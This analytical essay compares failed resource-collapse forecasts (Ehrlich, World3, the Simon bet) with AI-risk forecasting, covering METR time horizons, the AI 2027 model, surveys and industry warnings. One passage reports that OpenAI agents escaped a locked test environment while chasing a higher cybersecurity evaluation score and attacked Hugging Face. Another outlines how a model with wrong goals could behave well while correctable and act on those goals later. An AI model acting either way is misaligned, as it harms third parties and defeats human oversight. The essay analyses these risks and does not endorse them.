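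Next, journalists, activists and novelists retell the story without its caveats. This didn't cause Ehrlich's forecasts to fail either, since he popularised them himself and had included few caveats. It does help explain why so many people believe that *The Limits to Growth* has already failed. A sceptic who counts cases like this as failures will overstate how often careful forecasters are wrong. *AI 2027* now opens with a note meant to prevent the same misunderstanding. The note was added after readers took the title as a prediction, and it explains that the forecasters' median dates for human-level AI had ranged from 2028 to 2032. Landau-Taylor has some sympathy with readers who miss such distinctions, because careful thinkers are usually happy to lend their authority to the popular version.

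After twenty or thirty years, most of the audience gets tired of waiting and loses interest, even though nobody has refuted the argument. This loss of interest comes after a forecast has failed, so it can't explain the failure. People would get just as tired of waiting for a real danger that was fifty years away.

Landau-Taylor's history also includes a warning that is hard to classify as right or wrong. In the early 1930s Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation and that air power would do most of the damage. Air forces did destroy cities in that war, but civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. He counts Baldwin's prediction as a failure, which is correct for the claim that civilisation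 would end. Still, a government that had ignored Baldwin because earlier predictions of doom were wrong would have been badly unprepared for war in 1939.

AI risk fits Landau-Taylor's pattern, but he does not ask readers to dismiss it for that reason. He concedes that the failure of the popular stories may have little bearing on the more rigorous case, and recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits while remembering how much people like to hear that the end is near. His advice gives readers a reason to ask for a complete argument before believing in an AI catastrophe, but does not settle whether anyone has one.

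### Fatalism, stubbornness and coercion

Pessimists Archive alleges that Ehrlich and Yudkowsky share three more traits. The first is fatalism, and this comparison is stronger than the essay makes it seem. Ehrlich's fatalism helped cause his mistake, because he dismissed the technical remedy, growing more food, and put his hopes in a political one, population control. Yudkowsky likewise expects efforts to make superintelligence safe with present methods to fail, and wants governments to stop anyone from building it. If AI researchers turn out to be as resourceful as plant breeders were, Yudkowsky will have repeated Ehrlich's error.

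People can warn about AI without being fatalists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. Discounting forecasts for Ehrlich's kind of fatalism would therefore lower Yudkowsky's estimate but not Amodei's.

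The second trait is Yudkowsky's refusal to name a date for conceding. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, raises the related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they start to resemble religious ones. But Ehrlich did name dates, and his stubbornness came after his forecasts failed, so a refusal to name dates can't explain that failure. An untested claim deserves less credit than one that has passed a test, but more than one that has failed.

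Some AI researchers do now give dates. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This won't satisfy Khlaaf, because humanity's survival to 2036 would hardly refute an estimate that gave it up to a 90% chance.

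The essay's last comparison is between the coercive population policies of the 1970s and Yudkowsky's proposals. Coercion is a reason to demand strong evidence before acting on a forecast, but the harshness of a proposed remedy does not make a danger less likely. It could matter indirectly if people adopt a fear because it supports a policy they already want. Landau-Taylor makes this accusation about nuclear winter. He attributes the models largely to activist scientists who openly wanted to frighten world leaders, in a campaign that Ehrlich helped to organise. He doesn't show anything similar for AI, and it would be harder to show because many of the people who want to restrain AI have spent their careers building it. Their proposals also vary. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes an open letter, with more than 50,000 signatures, that called for a ban on developing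 superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Such a ban would be coercive, but it would apply to AI developers, whereas population control affected millions of families.

### Witnesses from inside the industry

Ehrlich was a biologist forecasting harvests and prices. Economists such as Simon and Solow, who thought about how markets respond to scarcity, disputed the resource alarms of the time. Anyone deciding whom to believe could see that the warning came from outside economics, though economists knew the most about how markets could relieve scarcity.

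Some warnings about AI come from the people building it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They warned of a real risk that AI's abilities would grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. They did not predict extinction or ask for a pause, and they disagree with one another about much else, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

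In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called on companies to slow down. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the agents had escaped from a locked test environment while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm like this might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

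Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind. A pause made little sense to him in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Ehrlich, by contrast, extended his deadline in 1971 and left the rest of his forecast unchanged. A forecaster who says which event changed his view is easier to check and deserves somewhat more trust.

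Insiders can see unreleased systems and the results of their own tests, so they have good evidence on whether AI is getting more capable and harder to control. Their evidence is weaker on whether an uncontrolled system could kill everyone, because that also depends on biology, manufacturing and how governments respond. Most AI engineers are outsiders on those subjects, as Ehrlich was on grain markets. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that an AI-designed virus would more likely than not fail, because the parts have to come together in the right order, at the right temperature and in the right environment. Soares answers that a self-improving AI could synthesise life forms in an automated laboratory. Xing's experience is of biology as people practise it now, while Soares's answer assumes abilities that no system has yet shown.

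Sceptics also ask what the insiders have to gain, since a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock-market listing when Amodei published his essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that the company had confidentially submitted a draft registration to US regulators. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the ways people read the essay, though he chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that would favour it.

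The marketing theory does not easily explain the warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that executives choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he hears the same people express fear in private. If they were using fear as advertising, they would express it in public and sound calmer in private. Coxon's account of private conversations is hard to verify, but accusing a company of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to help it sell shares.

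A better argument for the sceptic is that sincere people can still be wrong together. According to Landau-Taylor, Yudkowsky's predictions of imminent superintelligence helped inspire Altman, Musk, Amodei and others to create the AI companies. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before the systems that alarm him now. If people join these companies because they already believe that AI may transform or destroy the world, their agreement partly reflects recruitment, and 1,200 signatures are much weaker evidence than 1,200 independent opinions. Selection may also work in the other direction, since people who find the risk intolerable can refuse to join, and those who stay have financial reasons to think it manageable.

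Selection can change such numbers greatly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending an event at Harvard about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Their median answer before the event was about 50%, while AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a very similar question in 2023.

### What researchers at large believe

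Broader surveys reduce this problem because they don't depend on who chooses to sign a letter or attend a debate. The largest series began in 2016, and its organiser has led it four times, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The latest round went to researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They answered in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 10% of those invited replied, leaving 1,580 people after the organisers removed those invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

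In the survey's main question on severe risk, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. When the organisers combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. For AI development over the next five years, 34% preferred a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. More respondents had substantial or extreme concern about false information (83%) than about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%).

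A newer poll of 103 researchers, by Cybernews in October 2026, shows a similar range of views but is too small to settle much. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

These figures are guesses about something that has never happened, and the people making them may not be good at such guesses. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents gave a median date of 2042 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for machines that could automate every occupation. The two dates ought to be close together. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but he said that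 nobody knows how to estimate it. Many respondents may say "10%" just to mean that the danger is too serious to ignore.

The surveys show that concern about AI doesn't depend on the kind of certainty Ehrlich had. Ehrlich was sure that mass famine was coming. A researcher who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance thinks it probably won't happen, so she is not making his mistake, though her estimate may still be too high. Critics who quote only Yudkowsky are choosing the person most like Ehrlich among those worried about AI.

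### The 2022 tournament

Survey respondents don't have to defend their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which later ran the adversarial collaboration between sceptics and worriers, designed a more demanding exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people, some of them experts on particular threats and others superforecasters, worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers couldn't reward correct predictions of extinction, so they mostly paid for persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of smaller events that might lead to disaster, and correct guesses about what other participants would say.

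The median domain expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to a passage from the institute that Astral Codex Ten quotes. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, so these figures leave out a permanent loss of human power and aren't directly comparable with the survey's 10%. The two groups' estimates did not converge after discussion.

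Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, doubted that the experts were really experts. He hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a fraction of the participants. He also recalled that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. They were grouping the new predictions with failed ones, much as critics do when they cite Ehrlich.

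The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by 2025. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, including three standard benchmarks, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

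If McCluskey remembered correctly, the past failures of AI enthusiasts had misled the superforecasters about what AI would soon be able to do. But neither group generally underrated technology. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Although the experts were more accurate about AI, the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and a typical individual in either group did worse than a simple rule that nothing would change.

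The institute also found almost no link between people's accuracy on these short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Four AI questions are too few to rule out a link, but for now neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

Faster progress would not by itself have changed the superforecasters' minds about extinction. When the institute asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across the board) would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk rose only from 0.38% to 1%. They disagreed with the worriers mostly about what such a system would do.

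Ehrlich's record shows that a forecaster can be right about a trend and wrong about its dangers. He correctly predicted that population would keep growing, but the mass famine he expected did not follow. Researchers who expected AI to improve quickly have also been right about the trend, but they still have to show that people will lose control of AI.

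## Extrapolated exponentials and computer models

The resource forecasters and the AI forecasters also used similar methods. They extended growth curves into the future, and some of them built computer models to show where the growth would lead. A reader commenting on *Notes on “The Limits to Growth” and surrounding material* remarked that both camps take existing exponential trends very seriously. If these methods misled people in the 1970s, they may be misleading people about AI now, depending on what went wrong the first time.

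### The exponential reserve index

A quantity that grows by a fixed percentage each year doubles at regular intervals. Meadows and colleagues used chromium to show how quickly the doublings add up. Known reserves were about 775 million tonnes, and mines produced 1.85 million tonnes a year, so the reserves would last about 420 years at that rate. But use was growing by 2.6% a year, and if that growth continued, the reserves would last about 95 years.

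Call the number of years left at constant use s, and the yearly growth in use r. If the world uses one unit of chromium in the first year, the reserve holds s units. After t years, annual use has grown to e^(rt) units. Adding up everything used between now and year T gives (e^(rT) − 1)/r. The reserve is empty when that total equals s, and solving for T gives the exponential reserve index:

T = ln(1 + rs) / r

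For chromium, rs is 0.026 × 420, or 10.92. Adding 1 gives 11.92, whose natural logarithm is about 2.48. Dividing that by 0.026 gives about 95 years, which matches the book.

Because of the logarithm, extra chromium delays depletion surprisingly little. Five times the known reserves would last 154 years, only 59 years longer than the known reserves alone. Meadows and colleagues calculated that even if people recycled all chromium from 1970 onwards, demand would exceed supply after 235 years. They concluded more generally that precise assumptions about the earth's limits hardly matter when growth is exponential.

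The formula is correct, but the reserves used to calculate s were wrongly treated as fixed. Mining companies have little reason to look for ore they won't need for decades. As they use up their known reserves, they find more and learn to work poorer deposits. If reserves grow as fast as use, s stays the same, and anyone who recalculates the index each year will still get 95 years.

The error was large for oil. The book's table lists 455 billion barrels of known reserves, but the world has since burned more than twice that amount and still has large reserves. Demand grew more slowly than the 3.9% a year in the table, but that alone doesn't explain the error, because even with no growth the listed oil would have run out in 31 years, by about 2001.

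Meadows and colleagues also ran a more detailed simulation of chromium, in which rising prices led people to use less of it and switch to other metals. This extended the supply to 125 years, and doubling the reserves added only another 20. But the simulation still assumed a fixed total, which had caused the problem in the simpler calculation.

### Five more doublings

The best-known exponential in AI forecasting is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure, comparing AI models with experts timed on the same tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The paper attributes most of the growth to models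 becoming more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes, reasoning, and using tools.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised version of the measure with more tasks. It put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. That is 31 times as long, or almost exactly five doublings. The date when AI reaches a month-long time horizon therefore depends on the doubling time, and METR's estimate of that depends on which years it counts.

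| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Time from 320 minutes to 167 hours | Date reached, from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 15 months | Early 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 21 months | Autumn 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | About 32 months | Mid-2028 |

The choice of trend matters much more than the starting point. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At the fastest doubling time, starting from the bottom of that range instead of the top delays the projected date of the month-long task by about six months, while choosing the slowest trend instead of the fastest delays it by about 17 months.

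METR has since corrected its figures, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, March 2026). Starting the extrapolation 20% lower adds about a third of a doubling, or one to two months.

Newer models have so far kept up with the fastest trend. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March. The tripling from 320 minutes to 16 hours took about four months. At the 196-day rate it would have taken ten. Other estimates show slightly slower growth. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), put the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure that requires 80% success. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*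 gave 4 to 4.5 months. Both are close to the middle row of the table.

METR warns on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also described its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. METR doesn't have enough 167-hour tasks, so nobody can yet check whether AI is on course for a horizon that long.

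The lengths of METR's long tasks are also less certain than those of its short ones. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five, and it estimated the rest. The choice of tasks affects the trend too. When METR changed them in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Higher estimates for newer models and lower estimates for older ones made the curve steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new set of tasks is better, but a forecaster should not treat the drop from 165 to 131 days as evidence that AI progress sped up.

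Even a perfect measurement of an AI system's time horizon would not measure the danger people fear. A system with a 167-hour horizon would fail at half of the month-long tasks METR gave it. Those tasks have clear goals that a computer can usually score, unlike much of what people do in a month at work. The ability to complete a month-long software project does not by itself imply a wish or a plan to do harm. At most, the extrapolation supports a claim about when AI will be able to do long technical projects.

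### The limits argument turned on AI

The two extrapolations depend on opposite assumptions about limits. The forecast that chromium would run out assumed that growth would meet a fixed limit, and the resource forecasters were wrong because the limit moved. The forecast that AI will reach a month-long horizon assumes that growth will continue for five more doublings without meeting a limit. If that forecast is wrong, it will probably be because a limit stopped the growth.

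This puts many sceptics in an odd position, because they apply the argument of *The Limits to Growth* to AI. They say that AI companies will run out of data, electricity or computing power, and that every exponential eventually flattens. AI enthusiasts give the economists' answer to Meadows and colleagues when they reply that engineers will design more efficient chips, make artificial training data and invent better algorithms.

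The sceptics' version may be right even if the older one was wrong. Engineers can't shrink transistors much further. AI companies have already trained their models on a large share of the good text on the internet, and each further improvement tends to need much more data and computing power than the last. A system that has learned from everything people have written must then find things out for itself, and experiments take time. A thousand copies of an AI can run a thousand drug trials at once, but each trial still lasts as long as the patients take to respond. Part of the speed-up since 2024 may also be temporary. It came while companies were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. They could multiply that spending many times while it was a small part of the total, but they can't keep doing so once it is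 most of it.

The human brain is the best evidence that these limits are not close. It runs on about 20 watts, and children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs. That the brain is so much more efficient than present AI suggests that there is room for better algorithms, though we can't infer from this how soon anyone will find them.

People who predicted that a physical shortage would soon halt growth were mostly wrong, because they underestimated how well others would get around it. Someone who takes that lesson from Ehrlich should be more inclined to think that AI progress will continue. A sceptic can avoid this conclusion by drawing the weaker lesson that people who extend a curve a long way are often wrong, in either direction. That lesson is sensible, but it only widens the range of dates by which AI might complete the month-long task. It makes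 both 2027 and 2045 more plausible, and gives no reason to think that AI will never complete it.

Which extrapolation goes further also depends on whether it is measured in years or doublings. The chromium calculation covers 95 years, and the slowest AI one covers less than three. But at 2.6% annual growth, chromium use doubles every 27 years, so chromium runs out after only about three and a half doublings, whereas AI needs five to reach the month-long task. The AI forecast is safer if trends break because the world changes over time, but riskier if they break because each doubling costs more than the last. AI training has become much more expensive, though METR's estimates still went through more than six doublings between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Opus 4.5.

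A limit on AI progress reduces the risk only if it comes early enough. Bacteria in a dish stop multiplying only after they have filled it. Sceptics who expect AI progress to flatten usually expect this to happen near the level of a very capable person, but the fact that every exponential ends doesn't establish that this one will end there. There is no obvious reason for silicon chips to have the same limits as the human brain, whose size is constrained by the birth canal.

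### How World3 works

The reserve index treats each mineral separately. World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, linked resources to everything else it simulated, so a shortage in one part could cause trouble in another. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), by Brian Hayes, explains the model as a system of plumbing. Tanks hold stocks, such as people, factories or farmland. Pipes carry flows in and out, and valves control how fast each flow runs. At every step, the computer updates each stock by adding what flowed in and subtracting what flowed out, which for population are births and deaths.

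Some feedback loops in the model speed up growth. Factories produce goods, including machines for building more factories, so industry grows faster the larger it gets. Other loops restrain growth. More people means less food per person, which raises the death rate and lowers the population again. These effects are often delayed. In a separate simulation of the pesticide DDT, the amount in fish kept rising for more than ten years after farmers began to use less of it. Delays like this allow growth in the model to overshoot a limit instead of levelling off below it.

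In the standard run, Meadows and colleagues assumed that the world had 250 years' worth of resources left in 1970, at that year's rate of use. As industry grows, mines work poorer deposits, and extracting each tonne takes more machinery. That leaves less to invest in new factories. Eventually factories wear out faster than anyone replaces them, and industry shrinks. Farms that rely on industry for fertiliser and machinery then produce less food. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls as hunger and poor health care push up the death rate.

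Meadows and colleagues then added better technology to the model. In the scenario with doubled resources, recycling that cut the need for new materials by three quarters didn't prevent the pollution collapse. When they also cut pollution per unit of output by three quarters, population and industry grew larger, but then farmland ran short and people starved. A reader could easily conclude that technology can't prevent collapse.

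However, Meadows and colleagues had modelled recycling and pollution control as technologies that each began in 1975, made their full improvement, and never improved again. The economists at Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, testified that the model's makers had biased their case by "letting some things grow exponentially and others not". Population, capital and pollution could compound from year to year, while the technologies that might relieve the pressure improved only in steps, if at all.

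The reserve index shows how much this matters. Suppose a single invention in 1970 cuts the chromium needed for each unit of output by three quarters, with no further improvement. The reserve then lasts about 146 years instead of 95. If engineers instead reduce the need by only 2% every year, use grows by 0.6% a year and the reserve lasts 210 years. If they manage 3% a year, total use falls slowly and the known reserve never runs out, because it holds 420 times the first year's use and all future use adds up to only 250 times the first year's.

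### Nordhaus and the Sussex group

In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus published the most famous attack on these models, "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data". His main target was World2, an earlier model by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester that the *Limits* team built on. Nordhaus complained that none of its relationships came from real data. In an interview in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974), he said that population in the model grows faster as people get richer, when nearly every study had found the reverse. He also said that nobody in the model invents anything, and that people do not respond to rising prices by economising or recycling.

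The complaint about population doesn't hold up well. Forrester replied that Nordhaus had taken one equation out of the model and compared it with data on real countries, whose birth rates also depend on several other things. Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018), an essay by the chemist Ugo Bardi, reports that when Forrester ran the complete model, birth rates fell with rising income much as they do in reality. Turner (2014) similarly criticizes Nordhaus's later work for judging single equations without their feedbacks. In any case, Meadows and colleagues explicitly built World3 so that people want fewer children as industry grows.

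The complaint about inventions is much stronger. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, restated it with a model simple enough to solve by hand. Output depends on labour, capital, land and natural resources. Population grows by 1% a year, land is fixed, and people use up half a per cent of the remaining resources each year. Without new technology, income per person is bound to fall, because more people share the same land and the resources run down. To find out how much technical progress would prevent this, Nordhaus added up the two drags:

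h > (0.2 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.005) = 0.0025

Here h is the yearly rise in what people can produce from the same inputs, 0.2 is the share of output that goes to land and natural resources, and 0.1 is the share that goes to natural resources alone. Living standards rise indefinitely if h is above 0.25% a year and decline indefinitely if it is below that. Nordhaus put the historical rate in developed countries at 1 to 2% a year, at least four times what his model required.

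Defenders of *The Limits to Growth* can fairly object that Nordhaus also chose an assumption that suited him. In his model, people can always make up for a shrinking supply of one input by using more of another. He acknowledged this, and accepted that if each unit of output needs some minimum amount of a resource, running out of that resource is fatal unless technology reduces the minimum. He called this a "lethal condition", one of four, and conceded that even perfectly working markets could not prevent decline if any of the four held. He concluded that the dispute was about facts and that theory alone could not settle it.

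Nordhaus also reported that productivity in American oil and gas extraction fell by 3.5% a year between 1973 and 1989, as companies turned to more difficult deposits. He warned readers not to dismiss the environmental worries of the 1990s because earlier alarms had been false. Although he had spent nearly twenty years criticising *The Limits to Growth*, he rejected the same kind of inference that sceptics now draw from it about AI.

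In 1973, *Thinking about the future*, by Cole, Freeman and colleagues at the University of Sussex, examined the model in more detail, with chapters on resources, population, farming, industry and pollution. When the group added modest, steady technical progress to the parts that lacked it, the collapse moved further and further into the future. The model could produce continued growth as readily as catastrophe, depending on an assumption that its makers had scarcely discussed. Christopher Freeman called his chapter "Malthus with a computer", after the English economist who had argued in 1798 that population tends to outrun food.

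Turner objects that some of the essays in the Sussex book were ideological and attacked the modellers personally, and he cites Bardi's view that the technical chapters fail too. The better answer, in Meadows and colleagues' own book, is that new technology takes capital and materials and gets more expensive as it approaches perfection. Stopping all the organic waste from one sugar plant, for example, would cost 100 times as much as stopping 30% of it. Steady progress on everything can't last forever, but if population levels off during this century, technology only has to keep ahead until then. A model that allowed no steady progress in technology could not show that possibility.

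Nordhaus describes the baseline run in *Beyond the Limits*, the modellers' 1992 sequel. In the run, food production per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades, and industrial output per person peaks around 2010. Both have instead kept rising past those dates. The modellers always said that their timing was unreliable, so this does not refute the general claim that growth will end in collapse. But the progress missing from the model was enough to keep food production growing for at least another thirty years.

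Hayes judged World3 after rewriting it line by line. It has about 150 equations, but only 33 of them describe stocks and flows, which have to balance like a bank account. The others describe influences, such as the effect of health services on life expectancy, and can take almost any form. They depend on more than 400 numbers that somebody had to choose, and the team did no statistical analysis of the possible errors. Hayes points out that climate models also have stocks, flows and feedbacks, but they rest on well-understood physics and decades of careful measurement. He accepts that exponential growth can't go on but considers World3 "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument".

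### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* bases its dates on a published model, which co-author Eli Lifland built with Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch. The model estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do the work of the company's best programmer, but faster, and cheaply enough that the company can run many copies. In the scenario, superhuman coders make it possible for AI systems to take over AI research.

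One version of the model extends the trend in METR's time horizon until it reaches the length of task a superhuman coder would have to manage. The forecast date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, but Lifland and his colleagues gave substantial weight to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

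On that curve, the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an endless series of doublings takes only 45 months. The starting point therefore has little effect on the date when AI reaches a given target. If the target is ten doublings away, AI reaches it in about 29 months. If the present horizon were a thousand times shorter, the target would be about twenty doublings away, but AI would still reach it in about 40 months. With ordinary exponential growth at 4.5 months per doubling, the same change would move the date from 45 months away to 90.

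In June 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal published a long critique of the model on these and other grounds. The critique found little reason in theory or data to prefer the accelerating curve, and showed that it fitted METR's past measurements poorly when extended backwards. Several other curves fitted those measurements about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The comparisons between World3 and later data have the same weakness.

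Lifland accepted several of the corrections and revised the model, which moved its dates later. He defended the accelerating curve by arguing that a system able to do every task a person can do, however long, has an infinite time horizon. If AI ever reaches that point, its horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or how strong it is. Lifland also argued that people have to plan around some view of when powerful AI will arrive, so even a flawed model can help them. Meadows and colleagues had defended World3 in much the same way. They wrote that the alternative was the mental models on which most political decisions already rested, and that a computer model at least had explicit assumptions that others could criticise.

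The forecast depended heavily on the model's assumptions. In December 2025 the group replaced the model with a new one, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than before, although no outside event had caused a delay of that size. The main reason for the change was that the new model assumed a smaller boost to AI research from AI systems that are not yet good enough to take over the work.

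In February 2026 the *AI 2027* team graded its own predictions for 2025. On the measures the team could score, AI had progressed at about two thirds of the pace in the scenario, though most of the scenario's descriptions of AI in 2025 had held up. At that pace, an event that *AI 2027* places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. One year of results can't settle much, especially as METR's measurements rose quickly in the months that followed. But by grading itself so early and publishing an unflattering figure, the team made its predictions easier to judge than Ehrlich ever made his.

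### Two kinds of sensitivity

World3 and the *AI 2027* model are both sensitive to assumptions that nobody can check directly, and neither has anything like the physics behind a climate model. A sceptic is right to give little weight to the precise output of either. But adding modest technical progress to World3 can turn collapse into growth, whereas changing the curve in the *AI 2027* model shifts the arrival of superhuman coders by several years without preventing it on most plausible curves. They fail to arrive only if progress stops short of that level, so the sceptic needs evidence of a lasting limit, not just a slower trend.

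World3 also left out steady innovation, which critics gave as their reason for expecting better outcomes, whereas the *AI 2027* model relies on innovation to produce the superhuman coder. If *AI 2027* overestimates innovation, its error is the opposite of World3's. A curve of time horizons also leaves out the possibility that companies or governments will see danger coming and decide to slow down, although one ending of the *AI 2027* scenario includes a slowdown. This omission is closer to World3's, because both forecasts may underestimate how people would respond.

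The failure of World3's dated runs is a reason to distrust long-range models with many uncertain assumptions, but it isn't evidence of which way the AI model is wrong. The same distrust should apply to reassuring models, such as Nordhaus's calculation, in which living standards rise forever if h stays above a quarter of one per cent.

The case for AI risk depends on these models much less than the case for collapse depended on World3. People can see without a computer that growth on a finite planet must end, but it might end gently, as families choose to have fewer children. Meadows and colleagues needed World3 to argue that growth would probably end in a crash, and without the model their readers had little reason to expect one.

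The *AI 2027* model instead provides a set of dates. It doesn't cover whether a superhuman coder would obey its developers. The argument that it might not is based on how developers train AI systems. They reward a system for behaving well in training, but many goals could lead to the same good behaviour, and developers can't yet reliably tell which the system has acquired. A system with the wrong goals could behave well while people can correct it, then act on those goals later. Yudkowsky and Soares make an argument of this kind in their book without naming a year. The argument may be mistaken, since it assumes a lot about what training produces, but changing the doubling time from 89 days to 196 doesn't affect it.

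The dates still matter to anyone deciding what to do. A government with only two years to prepare can't wait for better evidence, as it could with twenty. The extrapolations also bear on whether the condition in Yudkowsky and Soares's claim will ever be met. If AI progress stalled well short of superintelligence, their claim would never be tested.

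## Whether warning signs and prices would correct the problem

A copper shortage usually corrects itself. The price rises, so plumbers switch to plastic pipe, scrap dealers collect old wire, and mining companies look for new deposits. Nobody has to plan this or even know why copper has become expensive. Economists complained that World3 left this process out, and the omission explains much of why the resource-collapse forecasts failed. If a similar process restrains dangerous AI, the two cases share a mechanism, and the sceptic has a reason to expect things to go well.

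Copper shortages correct themselves because three conditions hold. The rising price reveals the shortage while plenty of copper is left. People make money by relieving the shortage. The shortage also hurts people who can respond to it, such as a plumber about to buy pipe.

Donors and governments, as well as prices, helped prevent famine. The Rockefeller and Ford foundations paid for much of the breeding of high-yielding wheat and rice, and governments in India and elsewhere subsidised fertiliser and irrigation. This helps the sceptic, because donors and governments can sometimes provide an incentive that the market doesn't. But these donors and governments could see the hunger they were trying to relieve, and the farmers who planted the new seed got the bigger harvests themselves.

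### A bet on five metals

In 1980 Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to name any raw material and any date more than a year away, and offered to bet that the material's inflation-adjusted price would fall by then. Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte. They chose a ten-year period and five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten), and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if they cost less, they would pay him.

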